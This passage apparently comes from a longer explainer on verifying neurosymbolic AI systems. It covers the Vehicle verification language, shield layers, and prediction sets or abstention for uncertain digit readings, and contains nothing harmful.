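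When Li and colleagues' combined system fell back on direct prediction, there was no program to check. About a third of its correct answers came this way. Li and colleagues suggest writing programs in a language whose basic operations are learned, but they regard how to build this at scale as an open problem. Explicit code could then handle more perceptual tasks, and a proof about any such program would depend on the learned operations.

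### Proofs that include the network

Sometimes a proof can replace the assumption about the network. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, 2026) describes Vehicle, a language for stating what a network must do, training it to do so and verifying the result. Vehicle can pass that result to a proof assistant, such as Rocq or Isabelle, where it becomes one step in a proof about the whole system. The researchers used it to prove that a mathematical model of a medical device with a neural controller stays safe for an unlimited time.

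This requires a specification for the network. For a controller, someone can write down which settings are acceptable for each set of measurements. Nobody has a comparable formula for which arrangements of pixels show a baseball bat, so a verifier can check the bat detector only for narrower properties, such as stability under small changes to the image.

*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) observes that guarantees for networks often rest on simplified assumptions or expensive procedures. One alternative it lists is a shield layer, which gives zero probability to any output that might violate a stated constraint. If the digits in a ledger have to add up to a printed total, a shield could rule out every reading with a different sum, but it would still allow readings in which two mistakes cancel out.

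When neither a proof nor a constraint determines a digit, the program can abstain or ask the user. Prediction sets could also help, provided new images resemble the labelled ones used to build the sets. With the ledger's sets {3}, {0,8}, {6,9} and {7}, program A could return 7, 8 or 9. The user should check the third digit first, because if it is a 9, the answer is 9 whatever the second digit is.
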